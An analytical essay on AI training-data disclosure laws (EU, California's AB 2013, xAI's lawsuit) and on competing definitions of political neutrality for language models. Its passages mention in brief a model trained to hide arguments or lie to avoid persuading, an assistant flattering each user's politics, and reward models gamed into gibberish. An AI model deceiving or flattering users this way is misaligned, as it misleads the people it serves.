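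Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that officials asked more than 30 companies about copyright and contacted developers that had not published the form. The AI Accountability Lab says the office is now investigating compliance.

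### California's law

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of generative AI that is publicly available to Californians. They must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that addresses twelve topics, according to the court order quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026).

According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), California's law requires developers to report the sources and size of their datasets, when they collected them, and whether they bought or licensed them. Developers must also report whether the data include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data, and how they cleaned and processed the data. The law covers processing more fully than the EU form does, but California provides no standard form and does not require a list of domains, so developers largely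 decide how much detail to give.

An earlier draft was stricter. After objections about trade secrets and feasibility, legislators replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" and allowed developers to give the number of data points as a general range. They also limited the law to generative AI and exempted some uses, such as operating aircraft.

Enforcement is also weaker than in the EU. The law does not assign it to any agency. Shen and colleagues expect the state's attorney general to enforce the law through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue only if the failure to disclose cost them money, and they cannot collect those penalties.

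Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025. It argued that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also claimed that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds. The judge found that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026), but did not make a final ruling on whether the law is constitutional.

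xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and in May its lawyers called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that the institute filed in July in support of the law. At about that time, CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* said that a decision was likely later in the year. Meanwhile, xAI has published summaries for two of its Grok models under the EU's rules.

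### What companies have disclosed

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a good example of what a leading company now publishes. The table compares it with what the Allen Institute for AI published about Olmo 3.

| Choice | GPT-6 Astra | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | "includes text from Common Crawl" | Snapshots up to the end of 2024 |
| Filtering | "curated and filtered for quality and safety" | Number of web documents left after filtering |
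| Deduplication | Mentioned for other public datasets, without details | Three steps, with the number of documents left after each |
| Weights | Not given | Set by topic and grade of quality |
| The text itself | Not published | Published |

OpenAI's missing snapshot dates matter because older snapshots contain text from publishers that have since blocked Common Crawl. The AI Accountability Lab found in August that most providers left out these dates and that none had listed the domains it crawled. In September, OpenAI filled in the field for domains with categories such as "legal and government resources".

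In the summary, OpenAI writes that it also takes steps to apply robots.txt rules for GPTBot to public web datasets. A publisher that blocked GPTBot but not Common Crawl's crawler may therefore have kept its text out of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also reports that it generated training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Because the form combines all stages of training, readers can't tell whether this generated text went into the base model or only into post-training.

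OpenAI's statement for California is shorter and lists only broad categories, such as publicly available data. Shen and colleagues found that Google had posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. In it, Google acknowledges that some datasets may contain copyrighted material and some include personal information. Anthropic's statement was the most detailed of the three and included some information about data processing. But Shen and colleagues judged none of them specific enough to protect creators or lead developers to change their practices.

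Blankvoort and colleagues scored the five documents they found in January on 242 points. Apertus, the Swiss model whose developers applied opt-outs retroactively, came first with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 came last with 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered the question of whether it had trained the model on public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The lab's December grades for GPT-6 Astra were C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness.

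These scores mostly measure how well a company filled in the form. Bria 3.2, a model trained only on licensed data, scored 95% for usefulness partly because the EU requires so little information about such data. A reader may still learn very little about what the training data contains.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a broader measure, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of the fall may come from new indicators and newly included companies. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that they tended to score poorly both on how they acquired data and on what it contained. These scores predate the EU's enforcement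 powers, so they do not reflect the summaries that companies published in 2026.

### Three choices as a test

One test of these rules is whether they would have revealed C4's word blocklist, GPT-3's quality filter and FineWeb's decision to remove duplicates within each snapshot but not across snapshots. Researchers know about all three because the developers chose to describe them. The table shows what developers would disclose if they answered truthfully but provided no more than they must.

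| Choice | Datasheet or data statement | EU form | AB 2013 | Access to the finished corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | Probably | At most "filtering" | At most "filtering" | Yes |
| GPT-3's filter | Probably | At most "quality filtering" | At most "quality filtering" | Probably not |
| FineWeb's deduplication | Probably | At most "deduplication" | At most "deduplication" | Yes |

Providers do not have to report a blocklist like C4's in the EU form's section on illegal content, even though word lists are one of the examples there. Most obscene words are legal, and the Google team used the list for a practical reason, which makes it a data selection practice. Elsewhere in the form, a provider that uses only part of a large public dataset must give its "general approach" to selecting that part. The phrase "quality filtering" would probably be enough, and a reader would not learn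 from it that GPT-3's filter defined quality partly by what Reddit users had linked to.

The EU form reveals more about developers who train on well-documented public corpora than about those who build their own from Common Crawl. A company that used C4 or FineWeb as a large part of its public data would have to name it, and anyone could then read the paper describing how it was built.

A researcher with access to the corpora could search C4 for the listed words and find them missing, or count copies within and between FineWeb's snapshots. GPT-3's filter would be harder to detect because it made some kinds of page rarer without removing them completely, so the researcher would need the unfiltered crawl for comparison.

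A description of a filter also doesn't show whom it affects. Google disclosed in 2019 that it had used the blocklist, but Dodge and colleagues had to rebuild C4 without it to learn which dialects it affected most. Shen and colleagues conclude that checking whether data are representative requires either the full dataset or a large enough random sample, and that existing policy does not require developers to provide either.

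The sample could be quite small. If a share $p$ of the documents belongs to some group, a random sample of $n$ documents gives an estimate with an approximate 95% margin of error of

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 0.07% of C4's documents are classified as African American Language, compared with 0.11% in the version without the blocklist. A sample of one million documents, less than 0.3% of C4, would be enough to estimate the 0.07% share to within about 0.005 percentage points. An auditor could therefore detect the blocklist's effect by comparing two such samples, one taken before filtering and one after, although the dialect classifier would still make mistakes.

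### Objections to disclosure

xAI argues that AB 2013 gives competitors "a roadmap" to its methods. This is more plausible for filters and mixtures than for the names of sources. Anyone can guess that a developer used Common Crawl, but the Olmo 3 team trained many small models to find a good mixture, and a rival could copy such a result for free. The trade-secret objection is therefore strongest for exactly the choices that determine whose text counts. A reasonable compromise would be to let an independent auditor examine samples in confidence and publish only the proportions.

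Disclosure can also expose a company to lawsuits. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer may rationally prefer a small penalty under AB 2013 to giving copyright owners evidence against it. However, the Commission designed its summaries partly to help people enforce their rights, so some legal exposure is intended. The risk also depends on what the developer discloses. A list of crawled domains might help a newspaper sue. A blocklist or a rule for removing duplicates would reveal little about whether the developer had permission to use a text, so legal exposure is a weak reason to keep processing choices secret.

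Another objection is that hardly anyone reads such documents or can check them. Shen and colleagues compare them to nutrition labels, which many advocates of AI transparency cite as an example to follow. In 1994, US regulators found that 48% of sampled foods misstated their vitamin A and C content, and they later stopped random checks. Training data are even harder to check, because a model can learn from a document without repeating it.

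Most chatbot users will never read a training data summary, but they can benefit if a few specialists do. Gururangan and colleagues, for example, needed more than the words "quality filtering" to rebuild GPT-3's filter.

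## Matching a distribution or treating sides evenly: two meanings of neutral

Even when a developer discloses what it did to a corpus, outsiders need a standard for judging whether the result is neutral. One standard is mirroring, which means reproducing the frequencies in some text or population. Another is impartiality, which means treating the sides of a dispute evenly. The two often require different answers to the same question.

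### One question, several neutral answers

Suppose a corpus contains many documents about whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. Of those that take a side, 60% favour the charge and 40% oppose it, and a base model has learned these proportions exactly. How often it argues for the charge still depends on the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. If an option has probability $p$ and the only alternative has probability $1-p$, a program running at temperature $T$ picks it with probability

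$$p_T=\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, this gives 60%. At 0.5, the formula squares both probabilities, which gives 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. As the temperature approaches 0, the program always takes the most likely option.

| Rule | Answers that favour the charge |
|---|---|
| Sample at temperature 1 | 60% |
| Sample at temperature 0.5 | 69% |
| Always take the likeliest option | 100% |
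| Match a public that splits 45 to 55 | 45% |
| Be impartial | None, because every answer states both cases |

Sampling matches the distribution of the corpus only at temperature 1. Programmers often lower the temperature to get more predictable text, which can turn a modest majority in the corpus into unanimity in the output without any further training.

The calculation assumes that one token determines which side the text takes. Suppose instead that supporters begin their arguments with three different words, each with a probability of 20%, while all opponents begin with the same word, at 40%. A program that always picks the most likely token will produce only arguments against the charge, although most of the documents favour it. At a temperature of 0.5, 43% of the generated arguments favour the charge. Low temperatures can therefore help a side whose members repeat the same slogan.

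The 45% in the table comes from matching residents rather than documents. People who write about road charges online may differ from the city's residents, in which case a model that matches one group misrepresents the other.

A model that favours each side half the time isn't impartial, because each user still gets a one-sided argument. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can be neutral on average and still biased in a particular answer. An impartial model would give every user the case for both sides, and a model that reproduces a corpus of one-sided articles won't do that at any sampling temperature.

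The 60% is also an average over different kinds of document, so a base model has no single default view on the charge. Suppose 60% of the documents that take a side come from planning blogs, where 80% favour the charge, and 40% come from motoring forums, where 30% do. The overall share is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%, or 60%. But the model favours the charge 80% of the time if the prompt reads like a planning blog, and 30% of the time if it reads like a motoring forum. If the prompt reads like a briefing from a parliamentary library, the model may well set out both sides.

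Post-training doesn't remove this dependence on context. Aldahoul and colleagues argue that a language model has no single underlying ideology, only patterns of answers that vary with its instructions and the role it is given. People have reasons to keep their views consistent, such as party loyalty, reputation and discomfort with contradiction, whereas any consistency in a model is a by-product of its training. Across 43 models, the researchers found that those that appeared moderate on average often gave strongly partisan answers on particular topics. A model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one topic and to the right of strong Republicans on another, so an average near the centre doesn't mean that it treats either topic impartially.

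### Why matching text reproduces its biases

The linguist Philip Resnik argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2025) that mirroring makes harmful bias unavoidable. He reasons that a model trained to predict text that people wrote has to learn the patterns behind it, which include stereotypes as well as grammar and facts about the world.

Resnik compares three statements about nurses in the United States. A nurse is, by definition, a healthcare worker. A nurse is likely to wear blue at work, which happens to be true and is harmless to use. A nurse is also likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, but it would be wrong to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. All three describe regularities in text, and the training loss does not mark the third as one a model should not rely on.

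Resnik also offers a definition of bias that carries no moral judgement. If $a$ is the input and $o$ the output, bias is

$$B=\frac{1}{D\big(P(o\mid a)\,\|\,P(o)\big)}$$

Bias increases as the output depends less on the input. An early OLMo base model predicted that politicians would answer "no" all 1,222 times, so its bias on that test would be infinite. A model that splits its answers evenly whatever the question would also have infinite bias, even though it would look perfectly neutral on a stance score.

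For harmful bias, Resnik compares a model's output with what it would be without information the model shouldn't use, such as a person's sex. A larger difference means the model relies more on that information. The paper's formula also takes the reciprocal of this difference, which looks like a mistake, because a model that ignored the forbidden information would then count as infinitely biased. To apply the definition, someone has to decide which information is forbidden, and they can't determine that from word frequencies.

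One objection is that people also write about why stereotypes are unfair, so a model can learn which inferences people condemn. Resnik accepts that a model can describe this distinction, but doubts that this removes the underlying bias. In a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, models associated African Americans with positive traits when asked directly, but showed prejudice against their dialect.

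Resnik admits that the paper doesn't prove that models fail to learn the distinction, and had trouble finding systematic studies of real-world harm from biased language models. The argument also assumes that developers train on a huge, unsystematic sample of human writing, so it might apply less strongly to a corpus selected to contain less bias. The argument is convincing about what the training objective rewards, but less convincing about whether harmful bias is inevitable.

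Resnik is no more confident in post-training. In Resnik's view, training on human ratings replaces the biases of an enormous number of writers with those of a much smaller number of raters, whom the developer selected and instructed. A critic of post-training could agree, but the writers' biases would still not be neutral.

### Measuring whether both sides feel fairly treated

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a test of impartiality called "maximum equal approval", which does not depend on how often each view appears in text. Researchers show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly includes their view. The best answer is the one with the highest approval among those that the same percentage of each side approves.

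In symbols, let $a_1(y)$ and $a_2(y)$ be the shares of the two sides that approve of answer $y$. The aim is to find

$$\max_y\, a_1(y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad a_1(y)=a_2(y)$$

The table applies this to four imaginary answers about the road charge.

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for the charge | 95% | 20% |
| Gives each side one sentence | 55% | 55% |
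| Gives each side a paragraph | 70% | 70% |
| Gives each side a paragraph and adds figures on cost | 85% | 75% |

Strict equality selects the answer that 70% of each side approves of, even though the answer with cost figures has higher approval on both sides. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once, which could justify choosing the answer with cost figures, since at least 75% of each side approves of it. Allowing unequal approval avoids rejecting an answer that both sides like better, but over many topics it might leave the same side slightly worse off each time.

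Neither rule depends on supporters' share of the documents (60%) or of residents (45%). Stray compares the idea to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view. The standard is demanding because a developer has to decide who the sides are and survey them. Some people may also refuse to approve any answer that omits a false claim they believe. Stray acknowledges that the method won't always give an ideal result, but recommends it as a democratic default where nobody has more specific knowledge.

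Stray rejects a simpler definition, that a neutral model never changes anyone's mind. In an early 2024 experiment by Potter and colleagues, conversations with several models raised people's stated intention to vote for Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. Whether persuasion is acceptable depends on how it happened. A developer could train a model until the shift disappeared, but the training would reward the model for hiding good arguments, or even lying, whenever the truth might change somebody's vote.

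More recent evidence suggests that ordinary conversation with a model may have little effect on people's attitudes. Aldahoul and colleagues detected no persuasion when models discussed policy without special instructions. Models instructed to argue for one side moved attitudes by over 10 percentage points more than models without those instructions.

### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues also define neutrality as impartiality, but argue that no system can fully achieve it. Asking a model to be tolerant and civil favours some values over others. A position midway between left and right is still political, and saying nothing tends to help whichever side is stronger. Neutrality is also hard to check, because nobody can fully know a developer's intentions or predict all the consequences of an answer.

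These arguments show that an answer can't be neutral between all values at once. They are less damaging to the narrower aim of treating supporters and opponents of a road charge evenly. Fisher and colleagues accept that aim, and quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They describe eight ways to approximate it:

| Technique | Main drawback |
|---|---|
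| Refuse to answer | May keep people from learning something they need, such as their legal rights |
| Give related facts without answering | May confuse the user or subtly favour one side |
| Present all reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable, and weak ones may look as credible as strong ones |
| Take a side but label the bias | The answer can still influence people |
| Treat all users and comparable topics alike | Leaves little room for personal advice |
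| Reflect each user's own views | May reinforce the user's biases |
| Publish the system's biases | Does not remove them |
| Have many models with different leans | Users may not know the leans, and some models may be unsafe |

The researchers also tested several models to see which of the techniques for single answers they used. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, presented several viewpoints on 99.3% of political opinion questions. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without labelling it on 20.8% of them, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did so on 8.1%.

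These models are now old, and GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own. Two people checked a small sample, with 75% agreement. Still, a rate of 99.3% suggests that post-training can make a model routinely present both sides, which the pretraining objective does not specifically reward.

### The US government's definition

Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, allows US federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles (*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, Federal Register, 2025). "Truth-seeking" means models should give accurate answers to factual questions and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means they should be nonpartisan and not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological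 judgements in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order's best argument comes from cases where developers changed a model's behaviour and made it less accurate. One example in the order is an image generator that altered the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings. A user who asks for a picture of the American founders has good reason to object to such changes, whatever the developer's motive.

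But the order doesn't define "neutral", and it names only one ideology as a dogma, DEI. It counts using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI, although researchers and politicians disagree about how far these concepts describe real effects. A commentary from Brookings, a think tank, raises the question of what being free of such dogmas means in practice.

The word "intentionally" makes the order relevant to base models. Suppose a developer's corpus favours the road charge by 60 to 40 because of what the crawler found. If the developer leaves it alone, nobody has intentionally encoded a judgement about road charges. If the developer reweights the corpus to 50 to 50, that is a deliberate decision about political content, which the developer may have to explain. On this reading, the order is stricter about correcting an inherited lean than about keeping one. This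 resembles the modest version of the neutrality claim, that a lean is less objectionable if nobody chose it.

The implementing guidance, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025), focuses more on what models produce. It restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for their acceptable use policy, summaries of the model, system or data, resources for users, and a way to report biased outputs. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The guidance expires two years after publication unless the office extends it.

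An agency that wants more assurance can ask the developer which pretraining and post-training steps affect accuracy, which outputs its filters restrict, and how it tested for bias. One suggested test compares a model's responses to paired political prompts, such as a request for a speech praising a Democratic senator and another for a speech praising a Republican. This tests for impartiality without reference to the corpus, though a model that refuses both requests would also pass.

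The guidance covers only federal purchases. It exempts national security systems and free open-source models, though it encourages agencies to check both. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a particular problem because the order doesn't define "neutral", so a vendor can pick a measure on which its model does well.

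### Treating the status quo as neutral

Legal scholars have long debated whether leaving things as they are is neutral. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. The law professor Cass Sunstein argued in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987) that the court's main error was its choice of baseline. According to Bernstein's summary in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (2003), Sunstein thought the judges saw the market as part of nature, when the law of property and contract had created it. They therefore treated a law that redistributed wealth as interference, but didn't see that legal rules had also produced the existing distribution.

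The strongest version of the neutrality claim treats the base model as natural and post-training as interference, but the corpus also depends on rules that people made. Common Crawl's ranking of domains, publishers' refusals to let their text be used, and a developer's quality filter all affect the balance of views before post-training begins. A developer who chooses not to adjust that balance leaves the effects of those rules in place.

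Bernstein disputes Sunstein's history, including the claim that the judges saw the common law as part of nature. In *Reply*, Sunstein (2003) agreed that his original article was not a work of legal history and welcomed Bernstein's contribution, but thought its account of the court was incomplete. Whatever the judges believed, the parallel with base models requires only that a distribution is not neutral just because it existed before someone intervened.

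The law professor Robert Bennett raised a more relevant objection in *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, his 1994 review of Sunstein's later book, *The Partial Constitution*. In the book, Sunstein rejects the idea that "respect for the status quo signals neutrality" and would require government to give reasons even for leaving things alone. Bennett objects that Sunstein uses "status quo" for many different things and never explains what counts as a good enough reason. Sunstein also relies on existing practice at times, for example when he proposes regulating broadcasters much more strongly than newspapers, similar to what American law already did.

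Bennett's criticism applies to base models too. Showing that the corpus is not a neutral baseline doesn't identify a better one, and people who want to change the balance need separate reasons for doing so. But one good argument for respecting the status quo in property law is much weaker for pretraining data. Sunstein defends private property partly because people plan their lives around what they own, whereas hardly anyone has made plans that depend on how much of the text in FineWeb favours a road charge.

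### Three jobs for a baseline

Much of the disagreement arises because people want a baseline for different purposes. They may need a reference point for measuring change, a way to limit how far training moves a model, or a default for how an assistant should behave.

A base model can serve as a reference for measurement without being neutral, just as zero degrees Celsius is a useful reference point although it doesn't mean the absence of heat. If a base model has a stance score of −0.4 and its post-trained version has a score of 0.1, a researcher can report a change of 0.5 towards agreement. The post-trained model is closer to an even balance than the base model was, so it would be wrong to call this change 0.5 of added bias.

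The researcher still has to specify which version of the base model they used and check that its answers depend on what the questions mean. With those precautions, a base model is often the best reference available, because it has the same architecture and pretraining data as the assistant.

**Anchor in training.** In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually train a reward model to predict which answers raters will prefer. Optimising for its scores alone can produce gibberish that happens to score well, as earlier work cited by Resnik warns. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, they maximise

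$$E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Resnik describes the reference as the original model, but in the common method OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022, the reference is the model after training on worked examples. Developers who apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model can use that model as the reference, and some recent methods leave out the penalty.

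If training reaches the exact optimum, the result is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model argues for the road charge 60% of the time and against it 40% of the time. If both arguments get the same reward, the split stays at 60 to 40, so the trained model keeps the reference model's lean wherever the raters have no preference. If arguments against the charge get a reward higher by $\beta$, the share in favour falls to 36%.

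The penalty doesn't prevent impartial answers either. If only 1% of the reference model's answers present the case for both sides, and those answers receive a reward $7\beta$ higher than the rest, their share rises to 92%. A base model can serve as an anchor because its text is fluent and draws on broad knowledge. The penalty protects these qualities, but they don't justify preserving the model's political leanings.

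A moral default for an assistant's behaviour needs a justification, and the frequency of a view in a corpus doesn't provide one. Almost nobody would accept talkie's disapproving answers about interracial marriage as a default for an assistant, although they reflected its corpus.

The best argument for using a base model as a moral default concerns power, but it doesn't give the base model's lean any authority. A corpus reflects millions of writers, whereas a company can choose a few dozen raters and tell them what to reward. People can reasonably worry about that and demand that companies explain what they change. But the writers never agreed to represent anyone, and the developer decides how much each of their texts counts. The worry therefore supports scrutinizing both pretraining and fine-tuning, and consulting more people about how assistants should behave.

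### Candidate defaults

If a base model can't supply the default, the default has to come from something else. There are serious arguments for each of the usual candidates, but each depends on a judgement that isn't obvious from its name.

| Default | Strongest case | Hidden judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Raw crawl | It draws on millions of writers, and no developer picked their opinions one by one | That people who publish more, and whose sites attract more links, should count for more |
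| Population shares | Each person counts once, including those who never write online | Which population to use, and whether a majority should dominate the answer |
| Equal space per side | Minorities get a hearing, and users can compare the arguments | How many sides there are, and which views are reasonable enough to include |
| Expert consensus | Experts are usually more reliable on factual questions | Who counts as an expert, and which questions are factual |
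| User choice | Adults can decide what kind of help they want | What the model does before they choose, and which requests it should refuse |

An even split depends on how the sides are counted. If some people want to charge only lorries, a developer could treat them as a third side. Opponents of any charge would then get a third of the answer instead of half, although nobody's opinion had changed. Dividing the answer by the share of people who hold each view avoids this problem but can leave a small minority with almost no space, much as Biber feared that proportional sampling would crowd out rare kinds of text.

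Experts can estimate how much a charge would reduce traffic, but they have no special authority on whether cleaner air is worth the cost to a driver on a low wage. Giving both sides equal space suits that second question, but it would mislead users if one side's traffic figures were wrong.

User choice works well when someone asks for a speech in favour of the charge, because the user knows that the speech will be one-sided. It gives less guidance when someone asks whether the charge is a good idea. A model that inferred each user's politics from earlier conversations and agreed with them would be neutral only in that it flattered all users equally.

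An assistant can use different defaults for different tasks. If a user asks about the road charge, it could rely on experts for the effect on traffic, give the main arguments on each side, and report the 45 to 55 split as a poll result. It could also write a speech for either side on request. The 60 to 40 split in the raw crawl would mainly help someone who wanted to know what people had written about the charge online, and even they would need to know how the developer had filtered the pages.
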